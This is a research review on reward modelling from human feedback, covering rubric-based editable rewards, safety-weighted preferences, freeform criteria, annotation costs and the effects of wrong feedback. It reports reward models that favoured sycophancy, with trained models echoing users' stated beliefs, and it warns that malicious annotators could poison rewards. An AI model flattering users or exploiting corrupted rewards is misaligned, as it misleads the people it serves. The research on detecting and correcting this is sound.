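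Changing what a scalar reward model values usually requires new preference data, because a developer can't easily find the part of the model that handles, for example, flattery. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward that a developer can edit directly. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, and kept 89 for their experiments. A language model scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The starting weights came from rankings by the model that the researchers were about to train.

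Those weights turned out to reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a student complains that a professor is unfair. A reply that simply agrees scores 0.8 on everything except sycophancy, and a balanced reply scores 1.0. If sycophancy has a weight of +0.3, the sycophantic reply's total rises to 1.1, and it ranks first. Changing the weight to −0.3 lowers its total to 0.5, so the balanced reply ranks first without anyone having to compare the two again.

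A response can agree with the user without being sycophantic, so the grader scored sycophancy by comparing each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. After the researchers penalised sycophancy, the trained models' answers depended substantially less on what users said they believed, including on topics left out of training. Changing the weights on goals can't remove a real conflict between them, though. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful.

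The person making this correction changes a number, and the words help them find the right one to change. This is a good reason to name the parts of a reward, but it gives little support to written feedback itself. The researchers chose the new weights themselves, so it is unclear how easily other people could make such corrections.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested an adjustable mapping on answers from people. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated racing car and judged whether each clip was safe. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, and the reward model learned to prefer it with a probability of 0.75. If only one was safe, the target for that clip was 1. With a target of 0.75, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a limited gap between the two rewards, but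 with a target of 1 it keeps falling as the gap grows.

The car then drove onto the grass significantly less than after training on preferences alone, but it also covered less track. The researchers trained more models with other targets and found that a higher safety target generally meant less driving on grass, so they could adjust the car's caution without asking for a new kind of feedback. They state as a theorem that their mapping puts safety first, but their argument shows only that, while the reward model is still unsure, an answer about safety has twice as strong an effect on it as an ordinary preference.

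Annotators can also choose the named parts themselves, as in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). A person who watches two videos of a robot plating toast might prefer one for speed and the other for hygiene. A single reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion and returns a score for that criterion, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same. The policy learns to aim for a given score on each criterion, and a user can change the targets after training.

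On average across four real tasks, this method beat the next best one by 38 percentage points. On a simulated task of rearranging objects, it scored 84% against 79% for ordinary preferences, a difference within the margin of error. As with the virtual dog, the annotators' standards depended on the policy. They first judged whether the robot folded a pair of shorts at all and, as it improved, whether it left wrinkles.

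### Annotators' time

Adding a reason to a judgement takes little extra time, at least when people can pick the reason from a list. In the racing study, people took 7.1 seconds on average to give a preference and 7.9 to give a preference with a safety reason. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people judging long responses to difficult questions. Choosing the better of two responses took 419 seconds. It took 455 seconds, 9% more, when people also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each.

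Most of that time presumably went to reading. But the extra 36 seconds had to cover marking about ten passages and ticking 40 reasons per pair, so marking probably replaced some of the thinking that a plain choice requires.

The extra detail led to a better policy. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a new pair of responses, one worse and one better. In comparisons by human judges, the policy trained on these pairs scored 1634 on Elo, a rating system from chess, while the policy trained on plain choices scored 1465. The 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but this estimate is rough because the gap's 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

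Torne and colleagues also found that reading or watching takes the most time. On the toast task, 295 pairs of videos yielded 1,477 judgements under 41 names, or about five per pair. Each judgement was about 50% faster to collect than a single overall preference. If that means half the time, five judgements on a pair take about 2.5 times as long as one overall preference.

Simple labels are quicker to give than preferences, but a developer needs more of them. In the racing study, a label such as "good" or "unsafe" took 1.7 seconds. The best model trained on labels needed 2,205 of them, which took 61 minutes. The best models trained on preferences needed 500 answers, which took 59 minutes without reasons and 66 with them. For the same amount of time, preferences also produced better driving.

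The time and money needed for free prose are harder to estimate. Participants in the grid experiment were each paid $10 and gave 772 pieces of feedback in about 13 hours, or roughly one minute and $0.34 per piece. Those averages combine comments with quick choices, so they don't show how much longer a comment takes. At 40 words a minute, typing 17 words would take 26 seconds.

Detailed critiques of chatbot responses cost more, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds that good ones are hard to get. A developer can use a predictor such as MetaRM in place of most of them, or settle for casual comments, which Luo and colleagues found less effective but still useful.

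### The cost of computing a critique

A scalar reward model computes its score in one pass, while a judge that writes a critique must also generate the text one token at a time. If the prompt and two responses total 1,000 tokens and the critique is 300, writing the critique adds only about 30% more computation, but it requires 300 additional steps that must run in sequence.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports how long it takes to train such a judge. When a judge with 7 billion parameters was rewarded only for its verdict, each training step took 156 seconds, including 95 seconds to write the critiques. Scoring the critiques too and updating MetaRM raised the total to 196 seconds, a 26% increase. For a judge with 32 billion parameters, the increase was 17%. These figures depend on scoring critiques while the judge is still writing others. Without that overlap, a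 step for the smaller judge took 289 seconds.

Whether written judgements are worth generating depends partly on the judge's size. On the paper's seven benchmarks, the best 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 68.7%, while the paper's 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4%. The paper's 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, beating a 70-billion-parameter scalar model that averaged 71.8%. The comparison is only approximate because the models had different training data, but it suggests that a developer limited to a small judge should probably use a scalar one.

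A long rubric can be expensive too, since the judge has to score every response on each item. A developer can reduce this cost by training a cheaper predictor to imitate the judge. Prasad and colleagues did this with probes that cost about a ninetieth as much as the judge. Judging is needed only during training, so someone who uses the finished policy doesn't have to wait for a critique.

### Disagreement and unclear wording

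People who comment on the same thing often comment on different parts of it. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.47 when people chose the better of two responses, but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. They argue that someone who leaves a passage unmarked might still accept another person's criticism of it, and that the variation shows the range of people's preferences. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the marks alone whether someone missed a problem or disagreed that it was one.

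The grid experiment had the same problem even though every comment concerned a path with a known answer. For each pair of participants, the researchers divided the number of labels their comments had in common by the total number of distinct labels the two sets of comments produced. The average was 0.10 without the tips and 0.22 with them. If each person's comments produced ten labels, about two would match without the tips and between three and four with them.

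Some comments were clear to a person but useless to the translating model. One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but GPT-4o wasn't told where either one was. Results also varied widely when the researchers gave the same comments to other models. Even for comments written with the tips, the share of exact paths found ranged from 9.8% with GPT-3.5 to 31.4% with Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning.

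One remedy is to have several models translate each comment. At least three of five models agreed on 73.3% of the labels when people had read the tips, and on 48.5% when they hadn't. Labels that all five models produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one produced. Keeping only the majority's labels would remove many errors, but it would require five translations of every comment and discard over a quarter of the labels even with the tips.

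Another remedy is to leave out unclear feedback instead of guessing what it means. The third version of the scoring method in *Learning through Discernment* first asks a model whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort don't count. Only a clear verdict gets a score, which is 100, 80, 20 or 0.

### Wrong feedback

A model trained to follow critiques may follow wrong ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by corrupting some of the answers about the racing car. When the answers included safety reasons, training held up fairly well even with 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips randomly changed, but it broke down once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

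The difference comes from the mapping, in which a mistake about two safe clips can only move the target between 0.25 and 0.75, while a mistake about safety can move it from 1 to 0. Errors in more influential answers have more influence too, so a developer should check those answers most carefully.

Efficient feedback carries a similar risk, because if ten comments are enough to train a reward model, one careless or dishonest commenter can do a lot of damage. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues warn that relying on fewer people may worsen bias and that malicious users could introduce misleading rewards. Tayal and colleagues add that a system that stores feedback can keep repeating an error or rely on outdated advice.

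Collecting labels from more people reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share, such as preferring answers that agree with them. An explicit rubric may offer some protection against shared mistakes by restricting what a reward model can learn. When Gaebler and colleagues trained on preference labels with a gender bias, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric-based reward passed on substantially less of it. The judge that scores the rubric items could still introduce its own bias.
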